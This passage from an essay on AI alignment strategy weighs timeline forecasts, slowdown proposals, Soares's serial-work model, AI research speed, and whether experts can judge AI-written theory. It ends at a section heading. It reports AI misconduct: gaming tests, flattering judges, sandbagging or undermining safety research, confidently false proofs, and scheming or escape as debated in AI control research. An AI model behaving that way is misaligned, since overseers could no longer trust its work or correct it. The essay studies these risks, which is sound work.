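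METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled did the most to change the group's minds. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Eli Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

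Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways, and most of their answers fell between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about its own work, which may be too optimistic. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

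As recently as August, the forecasters saw reasons to expect delays. Lifland thought a shortage of suitable training data might slow progress a little. Brendan Halstead thought AI systems' reliability and alignment might improve more slowly than their technical skill and hold everything else back. His model gave a nearly 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, but he thought that was too confident and lowered it to 80%. That left a 20% chance that even this lesser milestone would take more than eight years. He must have lowered that chance since, because he now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

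Others have allowed for much longer timelines, including the MIRI researcher who answered 52 years in the 2023 poll. Forethought plans for scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A forecast that can move by three years in three months may also be too early or too late. Still, anyone who accepts the November forecast can hardly see more than a few per cent chance that AI progress will be slow enough to give theorists until the 2040s.

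But all the AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies move as fast as is technically possible. Governments could impose a slowdown, so a theorist estimating how much time is left has to consider that possibility too.

### What the hedge is worth

Work that helps only in an unlikely future can still be worth doing now. Suppose, using invented numbers, that theory needs 15 years, that the chance of having that long is 20%, and that a finished theory averts disaster with probability 5%. Theory then averts disaster with probability 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. A near-term project, such as a better test for deception, is relevant in the other 80% of cases. If it averts disaster in 1% of those, its overall probability of averting disaster is 0.8%. Theory comes out slightly ahead because it is five times as likely to avert disaster when it is relevant, although it is relevant only a quarter as often.

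The lead is easy to lose. Each row below changes one thing in the example:

| Change | Theory | Near-term project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.8% |
| The chance of having 15 years is 10% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| The chance of having 15 years is 2% | 0.1% | 0.98% |
| Finished theory averts disaster with probability 3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Theorists have a 60% chance of finishing within the 15 years | 0.6% | 0.8% |
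| The near-term project is decisive with probability 2% | 1% | 1.6% |
| The near-term project is equally useful if AI arrives late | 1% | 1% |

The near-term project is the better choice if the chance of having 15 years is below about 17%, if finished theory helps less than 4% of the time, or if the near-term project is decisive more than 1.25% of the time. Nobody knows any of these probabilities to within a factor of two, so the calculation cannot show that theory is better. It does show that a 20% chance of having enough time justifies taking theory seriously, and that a 2% chance does not unless the theory is close to indispensable.

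After the forecasts of November 2026, the value of theory as a hedge depends mostly on the chance of a long slowdown for political reasons. If there is only a 5% chance that progress is slow for technical reasons, a 16% chance of a long enough slowdown in the remaining cases brings the total back to about 20%.

A funder can also split the money between theory and near-term projects. The best projects of each kind will presumably find support first, so the next one does less good than in the example. The two options are close enough that putting all the money into either would be overconfident.

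### Do short timelines give more leverage?

The example counts every averted disaster as equally good, but Forethought's analysis does not. It defines "leverage" as how much good a strategy would do if a given timeline turned out to be true, regardless of how likely that timeline is. People often say that short timelines have more leverage because the risk of an AI takeover is higher and fewer people are prepared for them. Forethought replies that leverage also depends on how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover.

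It roughly estimates that this future is 30–50% better if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if this happens by the end of 2027. A fast transition gives a few people more opportunity to seize extreme power and gives institutions less time to react. It also estimates that the 2035 future is 55–90% better than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. So cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do about as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

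Forethought thinks efforts to prevent takeover, which is mostly what agent foundations is for, probably have the most leverage if the critical period is two to ten years away. This weakens the case for theory that needs 15 years. If the future is worth 1 on short timelines, the middle of Forethought's ranges puts it at about 1.4 on medium timelines and 0.8 on long ones. In the example above, this adjustment reduces theory's 1% to about 0.8%, the same as the near-term project. The same adjustment would favor theory that needed only eight years.

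Longer timelines also bring more resources. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow 4- to 28-fold over 15 years. But governments and other funders would also have more time to notice the danger, and might deal with much of it without the community's help.

The right choice also depends on what a person can offer. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can do useful work now should probably focus on short timelines, whereas funders have more leverage on medium ones, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a year or two. So a theorist who could do good experimental work now has a reason to switch to it, and a funder with more money than good projects has a reason to fund theorists who could not.

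Forethought also raises the possibility that today's systems are unusually safe because they first learn from human writing and so come to understand human values. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would probably be much harder to align. If powerful AI takes twenty years, the leading systems may work quite differently from today's, and lessons from experiments on language models may not apply to them. Theorems about agents in general would still apply if the new systems met their assumptions.

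### Early AGI and late superintelligence

David Manheim, commenting on Nesov's post, argues that superintelligence may be a long way off even if an early form of AGI comes soon, and that aligning AGI does not necessarily help with the risks of superintelligence. He thinks people treat the future they find most likely as certain, and so undervalue research that would be very valuable if a different future arrives.

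The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters because agent foundations is mainly about systems more capable than people. An agent that reasons about its own successors is a more serious problem when those successors are superintelligent. If superintelligence arrives 15 years after AGI, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon is weak evidence of when the theory has to be ready.

The AI Futures Project disagrees about the size of the gap. In its scenarios, AI researchers build better AI researchers, so a Superhuman AI Researcher quickly leads to far more capable systems. In his August forecast, Halstead simulated the gap between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI with a cap of two, five or ten years, or no cap, each with equal probability. He also set a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case some steps cannot go faster. He thought gaps of five years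 or more would be quite unlikely once AI systems could also improve and build hardware.

The gap Manheim describes remains possible, but it supports a different kind of theoretical work from the 15-year plan. Early AGI systems would be available to do research during the gap, so human theorists would not need to finish alone. They would be useful largely for checking what the AI systems produced, which is closer to Nesov's case than to the hedge.

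### A slowdown as a source of time

Calls to slow AI development became common in 2026, but the people making them want very different amounts of time. MIRI's proposed international halt has no end date. Paul Christiano now wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

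The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence until the world is ready, but does not think they can prevent it altogether. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast, though the group considers it plausible enough to aim for. The group now forecasts an earlier arrival of superintelligence, so holding it off until 2040 would take a longer delay than the ten years the plan first described.

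A slowdown on this scale would suit theorists very well. It would give them about 13 years from the end of 2026, close to the 15 in the example, and help from AI systems. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in this scenario still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. In such a world AI systems would presumably do most research, including theory, so the "cautious decade" for solving alignment would contain far more than a decade's worth of human work.

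Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants something much smaller. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to advance alignment. By "pacing" he means that training continues but companies take long enough to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators to confirm it. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without humans.

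Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Over five generations of models, these waits would add up to 10 to 15 months. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

### Would a year or two help theorists?

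A short delay in AI progress would probably not give theorists enough time to finish without much AI help. If a theory is equally likely to need anything from 5 to 25 years and theorists have three years left, a two-year delay would leave their chance of finishing at zero, while a ten-year delay would raise it to 40%. A short delay would help only if the theory were already nearly done, which no prominent theorist claims.

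The extra time is much more useful if it comes after AI systems have become good researchers. The AI researchers in the earlier example finished their theory in 31 weeks. A one-year delay then would be long enough for that work, and two years would leave time for people to check the result and send it back once. The same delay today would give human theorists one or two years of ordinary work. So theorists have reason to care about a slowdown's timing as well as its length, and Amodei's proposed limit on using new models to build their successors would at least come at about the right time.

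The extra time from a slowdown might not go to theory. Amodei says the question for any slowdown is what people would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of those weak models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This is an argument for experiments, so a company that slowed down for his reasons would probably spend most of the time on them.

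His analogy does not apply to agent foundations, though. In 2015, before any AI system could have served as a test case, Soares and colleagues worked out why fixed rewards for shutting down fail. Theorists could have used a pause in 2023 just as well as one in 2027. Any government considering a long halt will face Amodei's question, and a research programme that can make progress during the halt is part of the answer.

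### Waiting until the time is certain

If theory is useful only when there is time for it, perhaps people should wait until they know that there is. Everyone could work on short-term problems now, when the decisive period may be close, and turn to theory if governments agree on a long pause. That would avoid spending effort on theory in futures where it turns out to be useless.

The usual reply is that nobody can produce trained theorists on demand. How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. Suppose training a new group takes four years and a trained group needs ten years to finish the theory. Keeping an existing group together then makes a difference only if the pause lasts between 10 and 14 years, because neither group would finish in a shorter pause and both would finish in a longer one. The *AI 2040* plan falls within that range, while Amodei's year or two is far too short.

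Nobody will know in advance how long a pause will last, and a new government might end it early, so theorists who can start at once have an advantage whatever its planned length. An established group of theorists would also know which approaches had already failed, and could advise governments on what would count as enough progress to lift the pause.

MIRI's reliance on an unusual kind of mathematician supports the claim that theorists are hard to replace. Forethought also says that not all work for long timelines "can be costlessly deferred to the future", but adds that people who work on short timelines build a community that could later turn to other problems. Some researchers could make that switch more easily than others, since years of running experiments on language models would not teach anyone to prove theorems about embedded agents.

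However, theorists can keep their skills without working on theory full-time. Thornley also works on experiments, and Wyeth planned to divide his time between theory and applied work. People like them can do useful work if powerful AI arrives in 2027 and can return to theory if it does not.

Full-time theorists are not very expensive either. Twenty of them at $200,000 a year each would cost $20 million over five years, twice what Dustin Moskovitz recently gave MIRI. The larger loss is the important near-term work that some of them might have done instead. That loss is greatest for the most versatile researchers, so a funder who wants this insurance should look first for people whose talent is mainly for theory.

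## Does the theory need years that more researchers cannot shorten?

Keeping a group of theorists together is good insurance only if money cannot buy the same progress later. Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* (2022) gives the main reason to think it cannot. He was answering researchers who defend making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more. Soares thought they were using up calendar time, which alignment needs most, to make progress that a larger field could make later.

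### A model with 25 years of serial work

Soares supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 consist of pieces that each take one person five years and can all be done at the same time, so 180 people would finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding a second person would not speed up any of them. This work is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before.

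If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the four long pieces. Soares calls it "a death sentence" to complete all 900 years of the divisible work through research that brings AGI two years closer, because the long pieces would then not be ready.

He invented the numbers, and he says that his real view is more complicated. The model is easy to write as a formula:

calendar time = *S* / *v* + *P* / (*n* × *v*)

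Here *S* is the serial work in years, *P* is the divisible work in person-years, *n* is the number of researchers, and *v* is how fast each of them thinks compared with a person today. The formula puts the two kinds of work one after the other and lets people divide *P* as finely as they like. If the two kinds overlap, the total is shorter, but it can never fall below *S* / *v*. With Soares's numbers, the calendar time in years is:

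| Researchers | Human speed | 5 times human speed | 12.5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 30 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 1,800 | 25.5 | 5.1 | 2.04 |
| 18,000 | 25.05 | 5.01 | 2.004 |

At human speed, having a hundred times as many researchers would save about five years, and hiring any number beyond that would save less than three more weeks. Only faster thinking can shorten the remaining 25 years. Researchers would have to think five times as fast to finish that work in five calendar years, and 12.5 times as fast to finish it in two.

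This changes the earlier example, in which AI researchers working 50 times as fast as people finish a 30-year theory in 31 weeks. If "50 times" instead means 50 researchers working at human speed, and ten of the 30 years are serial work that more researchers cannot shorten, the theory takes about 10.4 years.

### Why Soares thinks theory is serial

Soares considers research on the behaviour of existing AI systems easy to divide, because many people can observe it at the same time. He imagines a large number of people studying a single artificial mind. He thinks research that depends on having the right concepts is harder to divide, and doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without one researcher withdrawing for several years to rework the ideas.

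Soares also thinks fields often form around concepts that are slightly wrong. A new generation then learns the technical tools along with the flawed concepts. Some of its members understand the subject well enough to see what is still confused, and are young enough to find another way of looking at it. Soares sees this pattern in the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment theory has to go through this process three times, he thinks even a large field will not manage it in five years, and he considers 25 years optimistic.

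Quantum physics fits his account well. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg, who was born the following year, published the first full version of quantum mechanics in 1925. But a world war interrupted the physicists, and they spent part of the time waiting for experimental results, so the 25 years do not show how long the thinking had to take.

The record of agent foundations is also ambiguous. Nine years passed between *Corrigibility* and Thornley's theorems, but very few people were working on the shutdown problem. If there were five, they spent 45 person-years on it. Perhaps 45 people could have solved it in a year, or perhaps adding people would not have made the work any faster. And if the field is stuck on a single mistaken assumption, the idea that corrects it could come suddenly.

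One commenter on Soares's post noticed that his examples all came from mathematics or theory, which the commenter called "almost uniquely serial among human activities". Engineers have made much faster progress in wartime, when countries put more people to work. This criticism weakens Soares's argument about alignment in general but supports it for agent foundations. Another commenter replied that nobody yet knows what a solution to alignment as a whole would involve. Once theorists have a framework, many engineers could work on it at once.

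Others accepted the model but doubted that it applies. One thought it persuasive only if success requires a comprehensive theory. If a rough craft of alignment is enough for systems near human ability, people could follow the plan of Leike and Carlsmith instead. Another pointed out that giving priority to serial work assumes that someone can recognise it and assign the right people. If nobody can do that until a lot of ordinary research is done, the ordinary research has to come first. Both objections seem fair, but they concern how much theory people need and when to start it, not how long it takes to produce.

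### What more AI researchers can do

AI will certainly add many researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by nearly 100, and companies could run proportionally more copies of a given system. In Soares's model, a hundredfold increase in researchers shortens the work from 30 years to 25.

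Economists usually assume that adding researchers helps more than this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of three quarters, so a hundred times as many researchers work about 32 times as fast. It suggests in a note that a growing population of AI researchers might take on the easily divided tasks first, which would make each further researcher less useful.

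Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for dividing their work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology".

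His argument allows three outcomes once AI systems do all the research. If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, progress explodes, as the standard models predict. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, progress may be faster than today but will not keep accelerating. Forecasts that leave out this limit may be too early. For instance, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years.

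*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams of AI agents did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial reasoning, which they could divide among themselves. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, teams did up to 70% worse. These tasks are far smaller than developing a theory of agency, so the result is only weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if Soares is right.

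### How fast do AI systems think?

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The website *AI Model Comparison* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 68 tokens, or roughly 50 words, a second. People speak two or three words a second, so the model writes about 20 times as fast as a person talks. Smaller models are faster. In MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)*, a June 2026 ranking, the fastest model wrote 1,075 tokens a second and the second fastest wrote 358. Alderson, in *Speed vs intelligence*, thinks very good models may reach 500 tokens a second in 2027.

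By this measure, AI systems already exceed the 12.5-fold speedup that would fit 25 serial years into two. But a system that writes faster does not necessarily think faster. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its intelligence index, although Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. If both wrote 68 tokens a second, Astra would finish a task in about 7 minutes and Fable in about 19.

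A better measure is how long a system takes to reach a result of a given quality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, takes about 75 and scores lower. These times are simulated, and they don't show how long a person would take. Still, a near-doubling of speed between two models suggests that *v* can rise quickly for some kinds of work.

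METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. People often read it as a measure of the system's speed, but the system itself might take ten minutes or two days. According to Globaia, which republishes METR's chart, the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

Task length still matters for theory, because a system that loses track of its work after a week cannot carry an argument through years of steps. AI companies report that their models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Twenty-five years of work is about 50,000 hours, 1,250 times the 40 hours given for the longest of those problems. If task lengths kept doubling every 129 days, they would grow that much in a little over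 three and a half years. This estimate is very rough, because the trend comes from tasks with clear answers and agent theory has few of those.

Reports that AI makes researchers several times more productive also mix up working faster with having more workers. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, distinguishes this from how much more each researcher gets done. The parts of research other than coding limit the gain, as in Greenblatt's point about speed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. A theorist with ten agents on ten problems gets through more problems, but still has to wait for the answer to the first before developing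 an idea that depends on it.

So today's systems are probably much faster than people at work they can already do. Nobody has measured their speed at forming a new concept of the kind Soares describes, and if they cannot form one at all, writing 1,000 tokens a second will not help.

### If AI research speeds up and theory does not

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no staff and no chips. In their model, better AI improves the methods for training AI, which then produce better AI. They measure AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

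The acceleration sustains itself if the effects of the steps in this loop multiply to more than one. Research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1% more effort raises efficiency by about 1%. They also estimate that each 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1/0.065). Anthropic's engineers have reported becoming four times as productive over a period in which its Claude models gained 16 points. That is an increase of only about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains. But they also think the increase per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

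In this model, a more capable AI system counts as a larger number of researchers. That is a reasonable simplification for testing training methods. But Soares thinks greater numbers can't substitute for greater ability in theoretical work, where a hundred adequate researchers may not accomplish as much as one with the right idea.

Better judgment can also reduce *S* itself, because a theorist with better taste would waste fewer years on dead ends. According to *TasteVal* (2026), AI systems have been getting better at choosing which experiments to run, and each gain of 4.6 points on the index is worth a doubling of the computing power available for experiments. When the paper's estimate replaces Daniel Kokotajlo's in the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better taste alone sets off an ever-faster acceleration rises from 51% to 88%. But *TasteVal* measures taste in experiments, and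 taste in concepts may improve more slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to begin with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and to reach less well-defined subjects later. Powerful AI would then arrive sooner, while the conceptual part of agent theory would move little faster than before. Theorists would lose years and gain help they could not fully use, a trade-off Soares describes with a toy model.

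### What stays slow even with fast AI researchers

Even if AI systems learn to form new concepts quickly, some steps may still go at human speed. Jones and Tonetti call such steps "weak links" in their work on economic growth. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI progress slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

A few such years make a large difference to a theory with 25 serial years. The table leaves out the divisible work and shows how fast AI researchers must go on everything else:

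| Serial years that stay at human speed | Speed needed to finish in 5 years | Speed needed to finish in 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 12.5 times |
| 1 | 6 times | 24 times |
| 2 | 7.7 times | Impossible |
| 4 | 21 times | Impossible |
| 5 | Impossible | Impossible |

The step most likely to stay at human speed is people learning the new concepts. Adding researchers does not shorten it, because each person has to understand the earlier ideas before the later ones. If every revision of the theory has to wait until people understand it and can say whether its definitions capture what they meant, three revisions could easily take a year or two. People could skip this step by letting AIs continue the research without them, but then they would have to trust a theory that nobody understands.

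Experiments that require training a new model are slow for a different reason. Trammell points out that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but that shortening each one requires better technology, such as faster chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a forecast by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman that the largest training runs will probably stop getting longer by around 2027.

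Faster thinking can speed up pure theory more than other kinds of research. Altair's research needs no training runs, so the steps that must be done in order are mostly thinking, which a faster thinker can do in less time. A safety method that has to be tested on each new generation of models cannot progress faster than those models are trained. If AI researchers are fast thinkers as well as numerous, short timelines could favour theory over experiments, contrary to the usual opinion.

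Agreement also takes time. Soares quotes Planck's remark that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. AIs doing the research might shorten the wait greatly. A new copy of a system has no career invested in the old concepts, and companies release new models every few months. Trammell adds that copies can share code and records of their work without years of training.

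But the copies have also learned from the same papers, including any subtle errors in them. Trammell warns that their biases are highly correlated, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The agents that Wen and colleagues left without hints seem to have had this problem, since they soon settled on similar ideas. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied in their thinking than human teams. Until then, a million copies may quickly agree on the same mistake. The people who decide whether to release a model would also still need persuading, and unlike AI models, they are not replaced every few months.

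### How to find out whether Soares is right

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far they get in a fixed time. At some point extra agents will mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then see whether better tools for coordination change the group size at which this happens.

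Theorists could run a version of this on concepts. They would pick an idea that took people years to reach, such as infra-Bayesianism, and use a model trained only on earlier material, as in the test Clymer proposes for automated researchers. In one run, 100 agents would think for a day. In another, a single agent would think for 100 days, using about the same amount of compute. If the 100 agents found the idea about as often as the single agent, the work would be much less serial than Soares thinks. If the single agent succeeded and the parallel agents kept failing however many were added, that would be good evidence for his view.

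Researchers would learn little from the test if both runs failed, because a model that knows nothing published after 2019 would have far less to learn from than today's best systems. They would also need to repeat the test with several ideas, because one success could be luck.

Actual progress in the field would be more convincing. If many AI agents solved the puzzle of the five- and ten-dollar bills within months, to theorists' satisfaction, Soares would be wrong about at least one central problem. AI systems have already proved old conjectures, but this is weaker evidence against him because people had already supplied the concepts in those conjectures.

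## Can people tell sound conceptual research from convincing errors?

AI systems that could form new concepts quickly would produce many rival theories of agency, and somebody would have to decide which to build on. The value of human theorists depends largely on who can make that choice well. If any careful reader can pick out the sound theory, theorists have little to add once AI systems write better theories than they do. If only people who have struggled with the subject can pick it out, automation makes those people more valuable, because they have to judge every AI-written theory. If even they cannot, nobody can safely rely on the AI systems' theories.

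### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Some kinds of research are easier to judge than others. Of the three kinds Carlsmith distinguishes, work that aims to improve a measurable score is the easiest to judge. The faults Chen and colleagues gave their agents involved this kind of work.

Most sciences have no single number that measures progress. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well designed, what it shows and what to try next. They can disagree about all of these, but they usually come to agree as experiments produce new evidence. Carlsmith groups mathematics with these sciences because people have a decent record of telling whether a proof is correct, even without a computer to check it. Research is harder to judge where experiments are scarce. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, for example, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

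Conceptual research has no experiments or proofs to settle disputes. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, forecasting the far future and some political debates. He believes people have made progress in these fields, but they disagree more widely and for longer than scientists do, and he calls the human record of judging such work "pretty weak".

Agent foundations is part mathematics and part conceptual research. A reader can check the proof that a fixed reward for shutting down goes wrong and still not know whether the agent in the proof resembles the AI systems people will build.

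Even in ordinary mathematics, it can be a little difficult to tell sound work from convincing errors. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a test in which three GPT models proposed solutions to 125 of 200 randomly chosen conjectures. Some of the proposed counterexamples may refute only the conjecture as written, not the one the mathematicians had in mind. A program that checks every step of a proof would not detect this, but someone who knew what the mathematicians meant would. This kind of checking is harder in agent theory, where people are still working out what they mean.

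### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. In his example, a physicist can check a string theory textbook for mistakes, while most other people have to rely on what they know about the professors who wrote it.

Most judgments of conceptual research rest on both the text and what the reader knows about its author. A theorist reading a colleague's draft looks for errors, but she also knows that he is trying to get the answer right, not just telling her what she would like to hear. She has less evidence of this about an AI system, so she has to rely more on the text. Careful reading may therefore be a good enough check on human work but not on AI-written work that looks just as good.

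People can misjudge an AI's work even when the AI has no hidden aims. Carlsmith mentions systems that cheat on tests, systems that flatter the judge's opinions, and judges who don't know how to evaluate the work. Agent theory has few tests to cheat on, so the last two failures are more likely there.

People would know more about the source of an AI's answers if they trained the AI to imitate a researcher they trust. If the imitation were good enough, they could rely on it for questions where they cannot judge the answers, as they would on the researcher. Carlsmith considers it a very open question whether this would work. The method also needs a trusted researcher who has written enough for an AI to learn from. Agent foundations has very few such people, so even a plan to replace its human theorists would first need some good ones.

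### Why slop may be likelier than scheming

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth argues that disaster is most likely to come from slop, meaning plausible but faulty work that nobody intended to be deceptive. He imagines a company whose AI has reached roughly human ability. The company's alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence, and the answer looks fine at first glance. The team has only worked with weaker systems and cannot test the answer without building the superintelligence. It believes the answer, and the company goes ahead.

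Several precautions fail in his variations on the story. In one, the team asks the AI to attack its own proposal, and the AI produces arguments with subtle, lethal gaps, because arguments that persuade these particular researchers are much easier to find than a solution. In another, the AI comes up with clever reasons why the team's favourite ideas will work. In a third, a researcher invents a test for slop but unknowingly measures something else.

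The argument depends on developers training AI systems by rewarding the answers that evaluators prefer. Evaluators have predictable biases, so when they cannot check an answer, one that appeals to those biases can score higher than a better one. Training would then produce more slop in the subjects where people are worst at spotting it, including agent theory.

Wentworth was criticising research on AI control, which deals with scheming systems. He says many researchers put the risk of doom at 2–20%, which he finds a sensible rough estimate of the chance that early human-level AI schemes successfully. But he thinks most of the danger comes later, from a superintelligence that people wrongly believe they have aligned.

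Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, accepted this as a reasonable account of its limits but found it "very unconvincing" as a reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research. He thought that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was robustly good. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, and he wants people to study how to get it out of honest ones, which he thinks needs somewhat different methods. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither he nor Shlegeris had really argued for his own central assumption. Wentworth expects early scheming to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

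A commenter applied Wentworth's model with a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. Assuming each billion dollars improves the odds of surviving either stage by the same factor, the commenter concluded that both kinds of research deserve billions. If that factor is two, a billion dollars spent on control raises the chance of surviving both stages from 0.9% to about 0.95%, while a billion spent on aligning superintelligence raises it to about 1.8%. Both may be worth funding, but the second adds nearly twenty times as much. With the same factor for both, the gains are equal only if the two stages are equally dangerous, so Shlegeris's argument requires either a higher risk from early scheming or cheaper progress against it.

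Some models have already underperformed on safety research or undermined it, so bad work is not always an honest mistake. Deliberate and accidental errors look much the same to a theorist judging a finished argument, and she needs to understand the subject to catch either. Deliberate errors would be harder to catch, because a model would choose ones she is likely to miss.

Another commenter thought people would by then have good evidence of whether their AIs produce only slop, because systems that could align a superintelligence would presumably also be publishing elegant solutions to old puzzles in physics and biology. The reply was that the same systems would produce breakthroughs in fields where people can check the results, and slop in alignment, where they can't. AI systems already do their most impressive work in mathematics and programming contests, where results are easiest to check.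 The reply seems right, though a physics breakthrough that needed new concepts would weaken Soares's doubts by showing that an AI can form good ones. It would still leave open whether the AI does so when nobody can tell good concepts from bad ones.

### Experts checking proofs

Mathematics gives the cleanest test of expert judgment because a proof either works or does not. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people graded thousands of AI-written proofs. Only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that the graders accepted 43% of the proofs. It gives a human baseline of 90.4% accuracy in judging them, compared with 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best AI judges at the time.

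Accuracy of 90% is good for a single proof but poor for a theory whose results build on one another. The table assumes that a judge is right 90.4% of the time about both sound and unsound proofs. The second row assumes that more of the proofs are unsound. According to *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two researchers used ChatGPT to help settle a question about a well-known optimisation method and found that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were incorrect.

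| Sound proofs in the supply | Judges who must accept | Accepted proofs that are sound | Chance that ten accepted proofs are all sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | One | 87.7% | 27% |
| 20% | One | 70.2% | 3% |
| 43% | Two, erring independently | 98.5% | 86% |
| 20% | Two, erring independently | 95.7% | 64% |

A second judge helps a great deal, but theorists who learned the subject from the same few papers may not err independently.

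Experts can tell sound work from convincing errors, but it takes time. Another researcher who worked with GPT-5 said it "glossed over details" that sometimes took days to fill in. The models also tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that when researchers gave models false theorems to prove, the strongest one produced a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. A theorist who asks an AI to show that her favourite definition has the properties she wants should expect some confident but false proofs.

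Newer models are better at mathematics than these, and machine-checked proofs can remove much of the problem there. But nobody seems to have run a comparable test of experts on AI-written arguments in philosophy or agent theory, where the organisers would have no answer key.

### Agents that did the engineering and missed the point

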